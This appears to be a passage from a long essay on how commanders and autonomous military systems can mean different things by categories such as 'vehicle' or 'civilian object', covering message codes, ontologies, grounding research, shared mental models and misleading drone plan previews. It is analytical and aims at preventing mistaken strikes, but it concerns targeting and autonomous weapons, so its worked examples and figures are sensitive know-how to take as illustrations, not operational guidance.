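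One attribute is a type code. Butler's example, "a-h-G-E-V-A-T-t", describes a hostile T-72 tank from the general to the particular: a physical thing, hostile, on the ground, equipment, vehicle, armoured, tank, T-72. The truck by the farm might be coded "a-u-G-E-V", an unidentified ground vehicle.

The code's order lets a receiver with an older list read the levels it recognizes and ignore the rest. Even a program that supports only the first three levels can identify "a-h-G" as something hostile on the ground. With a fixed list of names, it could not interpret any name missing from its own list. However, identity comes second in the code, so an old receiver can read it even when it cannot read the description that follows. If someone wrongly marks the truck as hostile, the receiver may lose the fact that it is a truck but still read it as hostile. Butler concedes that the type is not the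 ideal place for identity.

Searches on these codes can also create a category mismatch. Butler suggests that a program for keeping friendly forces out of one another's way can find friendly ground units by looking for "a-f-G". Assumed friends have a different letter, so this search leaves them out. If a commander regards 20 vehicles as friendly but 6 are only assumed friends, the program finds 14, a recall of 70%. It misses the other 6 even though every code is correct and the search runs as written.

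The message also lacks a confidence score for the type, which Butler says was deliberate. Looking at a tree outside the office, Butler was 100% sure it was a plant, 90% sure it was an oak and 70% sure it was a red oak, so no single number would fit the whole code. The argument is sound, but it leaves the receiver with no measure of confidence in the type. Butler expected a later extension to handle confidence and had not yet needed one. Cursor on Target does require an error bound for position. A system that does not know its own error sends 9,999,999 metres, so the receiver can see that the error is unknown.

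Older symbol codes fill unused positions with hyphens, while Cursor on Target uses hyphens to separate levels. FreeTAKTeam's *MIL-STD-2525*, a page from an open-source software project, warns that this makes the combination ambiguous. The 2014 standard replaced the old codes with two sets of ten digits, so converting between the formats now requires a lookup table that someone has to write and maintain.

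### The tasking message

Suppose the commander now orders a search around the suspicious vehicles near the farm. In an example from Anduril, the objective of an area-search task is either a record's identifier or a point on the map, and neither includes the words "suspicious" or "vehicle". A person or a program has already decided which vehicles count as suspicious, and the drone receives only the identifier or point.

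This makes the task precise, and a drone with the right identifier is unlikely to confuse one word with another. But the drone can't use the message to check whether the truck fits the commander's category. The task also depends on the record still describing the same truck. Lattice can merge tracks that seem to show the same object and use one of them, the primary, to represent the set. If it merges the parked truck's track with that of a pickup that drove past, the identifier may lead the drone to the pickup. An operator who notices this can separate the tracks, and Lattice then prevents automatic software from merging them again.

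Cursor on Target puts tasks on a separate branch from physical things, and a task carries extra information about who should do it, who authorised it and where to send the reply. The code for a hostile truck has no equivalent field, so a program that launched an attack whenever it received "a-h-G" would be treating a description as an order.

### Formal languages for orders

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, which writes standards for military simulations, published the Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) in 2014 and its successor, C2SIM, in 2020. Both let command systems, simulations and robots exchange orders and reports without a person retyping them. A task in either language has slots for who acts, what they do, where, when and why. C2SIM also defines its terms in a formal ontology, from which developers generate the message format.

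A computer can check such an order for missing parts and, for example, reject a task with no start time. It cannot determine whether the sender's "vehicle" includes motorcycles, because the code for "vehicle" is the same either way.

McDermott and Folds, in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, propose a language called RECITAL that would combine rules of engagement, the commander's intent and transfers of authority. They argue that organisations almost always handle these separately, and that this is a common cause of control failures. The truck example shows this separation, with the truck's identity in a track record, the authorisation in a task and the rules on a card in a soldier's pocket. They also point out that designers of human-machine teams have to deal with two ontologies, one that people bring from their work and experience and one that the communication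 and control systems impose. A common language for orders makes the systems' ontology more uniform but does not by itself bring it closer to the one people use.

### Shared ontologies and a towed generator

A more ambitious approach is to give every system the same formal definitions. Basic Formal Ontology, which the philosopher Barry Smith and colleagues developed, supplies a small set of very general categories, such as object, quality and process. The Common Core Ontologies add more specific terms, including kinds of artefact. In early 2024 the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies adopted both as baseline standards for their work on formal ontologies.

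Supporters of a shared ontology make a strong practical case. With one shared vocabulary, 20 systems need 20 translations into it, whereas translating directly between every pair would take 190. The definitions are also written down where anyone can dispute them, rather than existing only in code. Software called a reasoner can check them for contradictions. If the ontology includes the rule that nothing is both a vehicle and a building, and one system labels a mobile command post a vehicle while another labels the same post a building, the reasoner will report the conflict.

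The reasoner can check only how the terms relate to one another, though. Suppose two systems, A and B, share these four rules:

Truck(x) → Vehicle(x)

Vehicle(x) → Artefact(x)

Generator(x) → Artefact(x)

Vehicle(x) → not Building(x)

A yard contains a flatbed truck, a diesel generator on a two-wheeled trailer and a brick shed. A's engineers applied "vehicle" to anything on which their detector finds wheels, while B's engineers applied it to anything with a driver's cab.

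| Object | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flatbed truck | Truck, vehicle, artefact | Truck, vehicle, artefact |
| Towed generator | Generator, vehicle, artefact | Generator, artefact |
| Brick shed | Building, artefact | Building, artefact |

Both columns obey all four rules. The only truck is a vehicle, every vehicle and generator is an artefact, and no vehicle is a building. "Vehicle" has the same formal relations to the other labels in both systems, yet A counts two vehicles and B counts one. If the yard belongs to a clinic and the order is to disable the vehicles in it, A's list includes the generator that powers the clinic.

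Pooling the data might not reveal the difference. The Web Ontology Language, the usual language for such ontologies, treats a missing statement as unknown, not false. B's data doesn't specify whether the generator is a vehicle, so the reasoner finds no conflict. It would find one only if both systems used the same identifier for the generator and B's data explicitly stated that it is not a vehicle.

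A fifth rule that no generator is a vehicle would settle the case in the yard, but not how to label a lorry with a generator bolted to its bed. If the ontologists instead defined a vehicle as an artefact with powered wheels, somebody would have to decide which camera images show powered wheels. Every definition uses further terms, so people eventually have to connect a term to sensor readings by means other than definition.

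The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to categories that a system can pick out from its sensory input, and building the other symbols from those. For a drone, that means going back to the detector and its annotators' rules, which differ on trailers and motorcycles.

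Defenders of shared ontologies could fairly reply that they never meant axioms to replace perception. A written definition at least gives the engineers of A and B a common text, and they might discover their disagreement in reading it, especially if someone asks how it applies to a specific case such as a towed generator.

### Vendors and the meaning of categories

Companies now often set the shared definitions. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that contractors own the definitions of terms such as "threat" and "readiness" inside US command platforms and can change them without notice. Kamien discloses running a company that sells intelligence and wargaming tools to national security clients.

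US law requires major defence programmes to use modular designs with open interfaces. According to Kamien, the requirement governs how systems connect but not what their categories mean, so two platforms could exchange data without error while each applied its vendor's private definitions. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 created a separate structure for governing ontologies under the department's chief data officer, but Kamien writes that it does not yet cover the command platforms that most need it. AI coding assistants make the problem more urgent, because an assistant tidying up a program may merge two categories whose difference matters in military doctrine.

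Kamien's main illustration is hypothetical. A vendor has set a platform's threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" using one adversary in one region. A different adversary starts moving forces in a way that a regional analyst recognises as preparation. The platform shows green, but the analyst would say amber. Because the definition is proprietary, the analyst cannot show the commander where the two judgements differ. The article does not document a real decision that went wrong because a vendor changed a category.

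Public documentation supports a milder version of the complaint. Anduril decides which types get their own icon and which dispositions exist, and Palantir offers developers a ready-made "Defense Ontology" of abstract representations of real-world things. But Lattice's type fields accept any text, so a customer can enter "towed generator". The integration's developer, who might work for the vendor, the armed forces or another contractor, decides when to apply that label.

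Kamien wants the military to own its ontologies, with a joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars to approve definitions and log every change. In the generator case, A and B already shared their definitions but differed in the rules that link each definition to a detector class or a map layer, so government ownership would not have settled it. The board would help more if it also had to approve those rules.

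Kamien also proposes that a label such as "military facility" carry the date when someone last verified it, the evidence for it and a deadline for rechecking it. After the deadline, software would keep the record out of operational decisions until someone rechecked it. Commanders would find this harder to ignore than the age warnings they reportedly set aside before the Minab strike, but analysts short of time would have to recheck every site whose record had expired or leave it off the target list.

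## Common ground and shared mental models in teams of people and machines

Kamien's deadline would make somebody recheck a "military facility" label, but the recheck would not reveal that the analyst and the commander mean different things by the phrase. If they do, a newer date only makes the record look more reliable. People who work together have everyday ways of catching such misunderstandings, which psychologists have studied since the 1980s. These checks work well when people are referring to a particular object, such as a truck or doorway, but much less well when they are referring to a whole category.

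### Grounding

In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says yes, and she then tells him they don't. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that the man had not managed to ask his question until she showed she had understood it.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity believe they share. Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to it "grounding". One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. The contribution is complete once both believe the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes, a standard called the grounding criterion.

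How much evidence people need that they have been understood depends on their purpose. In Brennan's example in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, if Don really hates being stood up in public places, he will want strong evidence that Michael has understood him. Similarly, a commander can accept a subordinate leaving out motorcycles when the purpose is to get a rough idea of the traffic, but not when it is to stop motorcycles at a bridge.

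Listeners also judge their own understanding. If they think they noticed an utterance but missed the words, or heard the words but didn't grasp the meaning, they have a reason to ask. A subordinate who takes "vehicles" to exclude motorcycles thinks the meaning is clear, and so doesn't ask.

Clark and Brennan describe several ways people make sure they are talking about the same object. A listener can point at it or offer another description, as when someone hears about a young gentleman from the park and asks if the speaker means Joe Wright. A speaker can name the object and pause for confirmation before saying what to do with it. People prefer to confirm names and numbers by repeating them exactly. In a study of calls to British directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number more than 70% of the time.

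Most of these techniques establish which single thing someone means, but a category covers an open-ended set. Pointing at one truck doesn't establish whether the trailer behind it counts as a vehicle. Rewording is more promising. Suppose a commander orders a subordinate to avoid civilian objects, and the subordinate asks, "Do you mean the places on the protected-sites list?" The commander can say no at once, because the question is in the subordinate's own terms and shows what the subordinate was about to do.

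The medium also affects how people establish common ground, because they tend to choose the techniques that take the least combined effort. A commander and a sergeant looking at the same map can point to the farmhouse and ask about it. With a drone on an intermittent link, every question may have to wait, so the commander will probably ask fewer. But people can reread written messages, which a commander might do to study a plan at leisure.

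### How much each kind of evidence shows

In 1989 Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer listed five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are continued attention, a relevant next remark, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a demonstration of what the listener took the speaker to mean, and word-for-word repetition. Kruijff-Korbayová's lecture slides, *Grounding* (2008), include the same five kinds.

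Repeating a message back is strong evidence that the recipient has understood a telephone number, but much weaker evidence that they have understood a category, because it shows only that they received the words.

Another of Clark's ideas, the "joint action ladder", gives an alternative ordering. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) applies it to teamwork. To respond properly to a message, someone has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Success on a higher rung counts as evidence of success on the lower ones, so by this reasoning correct action is the best evidence that a message was understood. For example, a colleague who replies by proposing a time for a meeting has presumably read the message asking for one.

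The table applies this reasoning to an order to stay away from civilian objects, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What the subordinate does | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | No objection | Whether the order arrived |
| Keeps listening | Attention | Whether the words made sense |
| Says "understood" | A belief that the order is clear | What the subordinate takes it to mean |
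| Repeats the order | The words arrived intact | What the subordinate takes them to mean |
| Asks how close is too close | A grasp of the kind of task | Which objects count |
| Describes the category in other words | The rule the subordinate will apply | Objects the description doesn't settle |
| Keeps away from a particular farmhouse | The right treatment of that farmhouse | Every other object |

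A plan preview that repeats the commander's own label is no better than a subordinate who repeats the order.

Even correct action is weaker evidence of understanding than the ladder suggests. Seeing a drone fly around a listed school does not show how it will treat an unlisted farmhouse. Inferring understanding from action also assumes that the actor could not have done the right thing without understanding the order. This is a fair assumption about a sergeant, but a drone can fly around a school simply because its map layer contains the coordinates. Relying on action to expose a misunderstanding is also dangerous when the order is to attack, because the first incorrect action may kill someone.

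### When each side assumes the other knows

Klein and colleagues extended Clark's ideas from conversation to relay races, traffic and surgery. In one of their examples, a senior anaesthetist returns to the operating theatre, finds the patient's heart beating fast and remarks on it. The junior colleague answers briefly that fast is better than slow. The senior anaesthetist infers that the heart rate had first dropped, and the two can start working out why. An outsider would not have understood this from the reply. Common ground lets people speak briefly, but they then have fewer chances to discover that some of it is missing.

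People who work together usually have a tacit agreement to look out for such gaps and repair them, which Klein and colleagues call the basic compact. The compact can fail even when nobody breaks it. Suppose a commander believes that a new lieutenant knows motorcycles count as vehicles, because the previous unit always reported them that way. The lieutenant doesn't know this and doesn't realize there is anything to ask. The commander takes the lack of questions as a sign that the lieutenant knows. Both then interpret later exchanges as if they shared more knowledge than they do.

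Looking at the same scene does not always help. Klein and colleagues warn that people can wrongly think they are seeing the same thing and interpreting it in the same way. They cite *Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues, 2001), which closely analyses how people repaired a single reference. In a later commentary, Koschmann argued that Clark's model does not adequately explain how subjective meaning emerges. This limitation matters for military orders because the model describes how a commander might find out whether the lieutenant has understood "vehicle", but doesn't explain why one of them includes motorcycles and the other doesn't.

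### How far people overestimate agreement

People would probably ask more questions if they knew how often others use words differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people know this. The first experiment had 1,799 participants in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Everyone saw 36 such pairs twice each. On every trial they also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

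People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random. Different people agreed with each other only 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. Marti and colleagues conclude from this average that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree.

That reading can't be quite right. If a share p of people gives one of two possible answers, the chance that two random people agree is

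p² + (1 − p)²

This is 50% when opinion divides evenly and higher otherwise. It cannot be 33% in a large group, so the published figures must be some other index of agreement, and the 50% figure may make people look more divided than they were.

The finding about expectations does not depend on that index. People typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when the true share was far lower. Most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody else gave their answer. They guessed higher for the answers with the highest agreement, so they had some sense of which questions were easy, but not of how unusual their own answers could be.

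Marti and colleagues also grouped people whose answers followed similar patterns. They estimate that two randomly chosen people would fall into the same group 14–70% of the time for an animal and 13–33% of the time for a politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and their answers formed a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

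These findings don't measure category mismatch directly, because two birdwatchers could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still identify the same birds as finches. The participants were also civilians judging animals and politicians, with no order to carry out and no shared training to draw on. Their overconfidence does carry over to commanders, since a person who expects agreement has little reason to check.

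A field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck suggests that military training does not remove the problem. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes the experiment. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of their intent, and their company commanders wrote their own orders based on those. Both then read two reports of unexpected events. In one, something prevented the company from carrying out its mission, though it could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished early and had to decide what to do next.

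The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, though 6 of those were not very good matches. The length of time two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of key terms such as "delay" and discovered this only when they had to act on them, even though they shared a profession and a doctrine. Most of the mismatches may have had other causes, since an officer can understand every word of an order and still choose a different response.

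### Working together with different concepts

One reply is that people can communicate well without sharing concepts. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that successful communication may depend less on maximising agreement than on avoiding conflict. They used computer models that represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Two models trained on different texts stood in for two speakers with different experiences. They then selected parts of each model so that its similarity scores fitted a common list of word pairs, as two speakers might adjust to each other in conversation.

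Better agreement on the list did not reliably make the two models' overall structures more alike. In some cases the structures became easier to align when the selected parts were uncorrelated with each other. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that differences in experience can even help speakers coordinate. However, the models did not have to pick out objects or complete a task, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

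The idea is clearly right in many ordinary cases. Let W be the set of objects a team actually meets. With H for the commander's use of a word and M for the other party's, as before, the team will have no trouble with the word as long as

H ∩ W = M ∩ W

Two people who disagree about whether "vehicle" includes motorcycles will still count the same number of vehicles on a road that carries 20 lorries and no motorcycles. They can work together for years without noticing the difference. Their success shows only that they agree about the objects they have met, which may partly explain why familiarity did not help the officers in Shattuck's experiment when something new happened.

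People can also cope with a real difference if they see its effects and can reverse them. Someone who asks for a bowl and gets a large cup can ask again. But if a drone omits an inhabited farmhouse from its keep-out areas, nothing on the commander's screen would prompt a correction, and a mistaken strike cannot be undone.

Kabbach and Herbelot themselves mention a case in which different words caused practical trouble between people and machines. When designers tried to build computer interfaces around typed verbs, researchers found that people rarely chose the same word for the same function, with agreement ranging from 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Two colleagues who use different verbs for deleting a file can clear up the confusion by looking at the screen together, but a program written to recognize "delete" can't act on "remove" unless somebody has programmed it to.

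### Shared mental models

Psychologists who study teams have approached the same problem through training. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed shared mental models in the early 1990s to explain how expert crews coordinate under pressure with very little talk. Team members have a shared mental model when their knowledge of the task, equipment and team is similar enough for them to anticipate one another. A radar operator who knows what the captain will need next can report it without waiting for a request.

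They distinguished knowledge of the equipment, the task, how members interact, and each teammate's skills and habits. Members do not all need the same knowledge. A pilot and a navigator have different jobs, but each has to know enough about the other's job to form compatible expectations.

Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) suggest in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* that, among well-trained military personnel, shared mental models are the common ground people have before they start to talk. A good shared model reduces the need for conversation, but it also removes some of the conversations that might have revealed that people were using a word differently.

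Holder cites an argument that soldiers can work together without explicit communication because they share rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". Two soldiers might both know the rule "if a vehicle approaches, stop it", and know who should step into the road and who should cover them, but still do different things when a moped appears because only one of them considers it a vehicle.

Researchers usually measure how similar two people's mental models are by asking each person how concepts are related. John Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly simulated combat missions. The students rated how strongly different parts of the task were related, and the researchers correlated the two partners' ratings. Pairs with more similar ratings tended to work together better and perform better.

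Another method, Pathfinder, turns such ratings into a network that keeps only the strongest links. One index of similarity divides the number of links two people share by the total number of distinct links in their two networks. Suppose a commander links vehicle to road, vehicle to convoy, convoy to fuel and road to fuel. A subordinate has the same links, except vehicle to fuel instead of road to fuel. They share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 60%. Other researchers ask people to draw concept maps or answer questions about roles and procedures.

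Now suppose both people draw identical networks, so their similarity is 100%. The commander may still count 60 vehicles in the area while the subordinate, who leaves out motorcycles, counts 50. Both believe that vehicles use roads and need fuel, which is true whether or not motorcycles are included.

Shared knowledge seems to matter for team performance. Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 65 studies and found a correlation of roughly 0.4 between team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and knowing which teammate knows what, and team performance. If the relation is linear, team cognition accounts for about 16% of the variation in performance. Much of the evidence is correlational, so some teams may have developed similar models because they were already working well.

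In a separate analysis of 23 studies, the same researchers found that shared mental models predicted performance however they were measured. But the models predicted how well members worked together only if the measure captured how people organised their knowledge.

### Shared and accurate models

Because a team can share a model that is wrong, researchers also measure accuracy, usually by comparing each member's model with an expert's. Bryan Edwards and colleagues (2006) followed 83 two-person teams through two weeks of training on a complex task and found that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did. Beng-Chong Lim and Katherine Klein (2006) studied 71 combat teams in Singapore's armed forces and found that accuracy and similarity both predicted performance.

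The appropriate standard for a category in an order is what the commander meant, which no outside expert can supply. Suppose a fleet of 20 drones all use the incomplete protected-sites layer from the first example. They would classify every object in the area the same way, and all would leave out the same 30 civilian objects. Adding more drones of this kind would not protect against the error, and a display showing that their classifications all matched might make the commander more confident.

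A team of people is less likely to be this uniform. In a group of 20 soldiers, one may have grown up on a farm and ask about the farmhouses. Klein and colleagues note that differences in background can improve a team's performance because they make members reconcile their views, though this takes extra effort.

### When the teammate is a machine

A person and a machine can work together well as long as the differences between their world models don't matter to the task, so Holder's claim that communication is impossible if the world models of a person and an intelligent agent are out of alignment is too strong. But there are good reasons to expect more differences between a person and a machine than between two people.

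Wray and colleagues describe an operator and a software agent that monitor an airspace together. The operator makes a rule for handling "fast-moving threats", but the agent has no definition of this loose category. In another example, under new tactics, the team should ignore aircraft that are not heading towards friendly forces, but the agent still follows the old rule of investigating any possible threat. They rank weak initial common ground and differences in perception among the most serious problems for such teams. They base this ranking mainly on their experience of building military systems, consultation with other specialists and official documents, not on an experiment.

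They are more optimistic about vocabulary. Because an air-defence agent has a fixed task and a controlled language, they expect few significant problems from cultural differences and little benefit from teaching the agent how each operator uses words. A controlled language rules out unfamiliar words but does less to prevent misunderstandings over familiar ones. The two systems that disagreed about a towed generator, for example, shared a formal definition of "vehicle".

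Wray and colleagues propose that the agent keep separate models of how it represents the situation, what the operator probably believes, and what the two have in common. In their air-defence example, the agent would send an aircraft to identify a possible enemy, while the operator would have it patrol elsewhere. The disagreement gives them a reason to compare their assumptions, which they would lack if they had happened to choose the same action for different reasons.

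The US Army has studied at some length how people talk to robots. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes 278 dialogues in which 93 people, acting as commanders, directed a small robot through a building they could not see. The commanders spoke freely and received text messages, a simple map that grew as the robot moved, and still photographs on request. In most of the experiments, one experimenter wrote the robot's replies and another drove it, without the commanders knowing.

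In one exchange, a commander tells the robot to go through the doorway. The robot replies that there is more than one and asks, "The one to my left?" This is an excellent example of grounding, but it only establishes which doorway the commander means and leaves open what counts as a doorway.

*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) describes another exchange, in which the commander tells the robot to continue down a hallway under an overhead light. The robot has moved since its last photograph, and the light is no longer in view. The experimenter playing the robot notices that the instruction doesn't match the scene. To repair the mismatch, the experimenter replies after about 45 seconds that no overhead light is visible and offers a new photograph. After looking at it, the commander gives a new instruction that refers to a red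 bucket.

Bonial and colleagues conclude that giving a person and a robot the same photographs and map is not enough, because they may assess the environment differently. The person may overlook something in a dark picture, and the robot's sensors may detect a low object that isn't on the map.

The conversation changed in the fourth experiment, when software began choosing the replies, although a person still drove the robot. The commanders received about 24,000 words of messages across 30 dialogues, compared with 11,000 or fewer in each comparable set from the earlier experiments. They spoke about as much as before but used only 320 different words, less than half the earlier variety. Lukin and colleagues suspect that there were more misunderstandings and that commanders fell back on simpler terms. The speech recogniser also got a quarter of the words wrong, which would encourage simpler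 speech.

A soldier who replies "executing" to an instruction seems to know what to do, but the same reply from ScoutBot, the Army's first automated prototype, meant only that the instruction resembled one in its training data. ScoutBot compared each new instruction with those in the data and retrieved the response paired with the closest match. If it could carry out the instruction, it replied with something like "executing" and passed the text on. It had no world model and no way of connecting words with objects, but it could still follow instructions such as "drive forward 10 feet", which need neither.

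Psychologists have begun to measure shared mental models in teams that include software agents. Beau Schelble and colleagues (2022) compared all-human teams with mixed teams in an emergency response simulation. People felt they shared less understanding with agents than with other people, and mental models were less consistently similar in the mixed teams. Clear goals and messages about actions helped the mixed teams develop a common understanding.

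Two large experiments from 2025 studied what people and AI produce together. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that individuals working with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral assigned more than 2,000 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent, and the people paired with AI were more productive. In both experiments, people could see the AI's work before anyone used it, so if the AI applied a word like "premium" differently than its partner did, the partner could rewrite the result. We can therefore infer little from these encouraging results about a drone that applies "civilian object" out of its commander's sight.

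### Which objects the label covers

The Army's doorway experiment comes close to testing a category, so it helps show what a typical measure leaves out. In *Navigating to Success in Multi-Modal Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2023) analysed ten commanders who each made two trips through a house with 15 doorways. The main score was the number of doorways a commander reported, divided by 15. The average was 58%, or 69% counting only doorways the robot's scanner had reached.

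A commander who reported eight doorways would score 8/15, or 53%, even if three of them were actually gaps in the unfinished walls. Lukin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot rule out commanders mistaking other things for the target. They subtracted half a point when someone reported more items than there were to find, but this penalizes false doorways only when the total is too high.

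The next table compares the measures described so far by whether they would reveal that two people disagree about motorcycles.

| Measure | What people do | Would it reveal the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings and concept maps | Judge how concepts are connected | At best indirectly, if "motorcycle" is one of the concepts |
| Questions about roles and procedures | Say who does what, and when | No |
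| Shattuck's situation reports | Decide what to do after an unexpected event | Only if the decision depends on motorcycles |
| The Army's doorway score | Report a total | Not reliably, because errors can cancel out |
| Marti and colleagues' similarity task | Say which of two things is more like a third | No |
| Tobia's yes-or-no question | Say whether a thing belongs to a category | Yes |

Only Tobia's question directly tests which objects a label covers, and it comes from research on the meaning of legal words, not on teams. Some team study may have included a similar question, but the usual measures of shared mental models do not. A high score on those measures is evidence that members agree about roles, tasks and the relations between concepts, but it does not show whether they would sort the objects in front of them the same way.

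People who describe a category alike may not apply it alike. James Hampton and Alessia Passanisi (2016) tested something close to this by asking people how typical various examples were of a common category and how important various features were to it. Individuals were fairly consistent from one occasion to the next on both tasks. But across five groups of participants, pairs who gave similar answers about features were no more likely than other pairs to give similar answers about examples. This is a reason not to infer one kind of agreement from the other, although the study used everyday categories and measured typicality, which is not quite the same as membership.

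The doorway experiment could have closed this gap with little extra work. The researchers already had a floor plan with every doorway marked, so they could have asked the commanders to mark on their own maps each doorway they counted, then compared the maps with the plan doorway by doorway.

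## Why a plan preview can look right when the categories differ

A floor plan would have been a good check on the commanders' doorways because somebody had drawn it without relying on their reports. A commander about to launch a drone mission rarely has such an independent check. Usually the commander has only a plan preview, which the software produces from the same layers and classes it used to make the plan.

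### From the order to the preview

In the first example, the commander's order is to report the vehicles in the area and stay 200 metres from every civilian object. The software first parses the order, splitting it into parts that a program can handle: a task (report), a category of things to report (vehicle), a constraint (stay away), a distance (200 metres) and the category that the constraint applies to (civilian object). At this point both categories are still just the commander's words.

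Next, the software binds each word to something in its world model, following a table that designers wrote earlier. "Vehicle" goes to a perception class and "civilian object" to the protected-sites layer. If M is the set of 170 objects in that layer, the planner looks for a route on which

distance to x ≥ 200 metres, for every x in M

and picks the shortest one it finds.

Finally, the software describes the result in the words of the order: "The route stays at least 200 metres from every civilian object." It could instead print "distance constraint satisfied for all records in layer 14", but designers want text that people can read. The map beside the description shows 170 circles and a line running between them.

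The commander reads the sentence as a statement about H, the 200 objects that the commander means:

distance to x ≥ 200 metres, for every x in H

A line that avoids everything in M is guaranteed to avoid everything in H only if M contains everything in H. Here M leaves out the inhabited farmhouse, so the line may run over it. The binding step replaced H with M, and the description step restored the original label, so the screen doesn't show the substitution. The preview confirms that the plan is consistent with the world model, but the person reading it takes "civilian object" to mean H.

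The requirement is reversed for targets. The preview line "All planned targets are hostile vehicles" should reassure a commander only if everything the system classes as a hostile vehicle (M) is also a hostile vehicle in the commander's sense (H).

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a real planner with roughly these steps. In a Pentagon project called IMPACT, an operator defends a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made template for a kind of mission. Software then chooses the vehicles and computes their routes, and the operator can adjust the plan or pick another. The operator can't see how the planner produces the options, and compares them by their results, such as fuel used and time to target. Two options can differ in fuel use and still rely on the same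 incomplete layer. Barnes and colleagues warn that an agent might misinterpret a command because its world model is misaligned with the operator's mental model.

Newer systems may use a language model to parse the order and describe the plan, which could make the preview more persuasive without making it more informative. The model might write that the drones will keep clear of homes, farms, wells and schools, which is a good paraphrase of "civilian object". From a human subordinate, this would be strong evidence of understanding, because the person who rephrases the order also carries it out. In the drone system, one program would write the paraphrase from the ordinary English meaning of the term while another planned the route from the layer. The specific assurance the commander received about farms would therefore have no connection with the circles on the map.

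A plan preview would be more useful if it showed what the system counts as a civilian object, for example "civilian object = protected-sites layer, 170 entries, compiled March 2024". A commander could then object to that definition, but would still need to know, or ask, what the layer leaves out.

### Checking 170 correct circles

An officer who distrusts the preview might check what some of the circles surround, but this tests only the layer's precision. Even checking all 170 circles would not reveal any of the 30 missing objects, because none of them has a circle.

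Now suppose a liaison officer has compiled a separate list of all 200 objects by visiting the villages. Someone draws ten objects at random from this list and looks for each on the preview. The first has a circle with probability 170/200. If it does, 169 of the remaining 199 objects have circles, and so on. The probability that all ten have circles is

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.189

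so the probability of drawing at least one missing object is

1 − 0.189 ≈ 0.81, or 81%

Eighteen draws would raise this to about 95%. Ten lookups that start from the ground are therefore more useful than 170 that start from the screen.

This result depends on the size of the gap. If the layer omitted only five of the 200 objects, ten draws would find at least one of them just 23% of the time. The result depends even more on the list being independent of the layer. If the liaison officer had saved time by copying the protected-sites layer, the list would have only the layer's 170 entries, and the chance would be zero again. Most commanders could not expect to get a complete list, but a partial one can still help if its gaps differ from the layer's.

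### What previews catch

None of this makes previews useless. They are good at exposing errors that contradict something the commander already knows.

| Error | What the preview shows | Could the commander notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | A search area over the next valley | Yes |
| Distance misheard as 20 metres | Circles a tenth of the intended width | Yes |
| Bad route | A line past a radar the commander knows about | Yes |
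| Wrong time | Launch at 18:00, not 06:00 | Yes |
| Wrong asset | A drone without a night camera on a night search | Yes, if the commander knows the drones |
| Farmhouse missing from the layer | No circle | Only with another source |
| School that has moved | A circle around the old building | Only with another source |
| Motorcycles outside the class "vehicle" | "All vehicles will be reported" | No |

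The errors in the first five rows are probably common, and a preview catches them with little effort. But a commander who has caught several this way may come to trust previews for the other kind of error too.

Official requirements do not clearly separate a preview that operators can understand from one whose categories match their own. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, required an interface to "be readily understandable to trained operators" and provide traceable feedback on system status. A weapon's preview could meet both requirements even if its labels covered different things from those the operator had in mind.

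### Imagery beneath the plan

Many previews draw the plan over satellite or aerial pictures. These pictures can provide the independent source that the circles lack, because a camera records a farmhouse whether or not anyone has listed it. A reader may see a roof with no circle around it and ask why.

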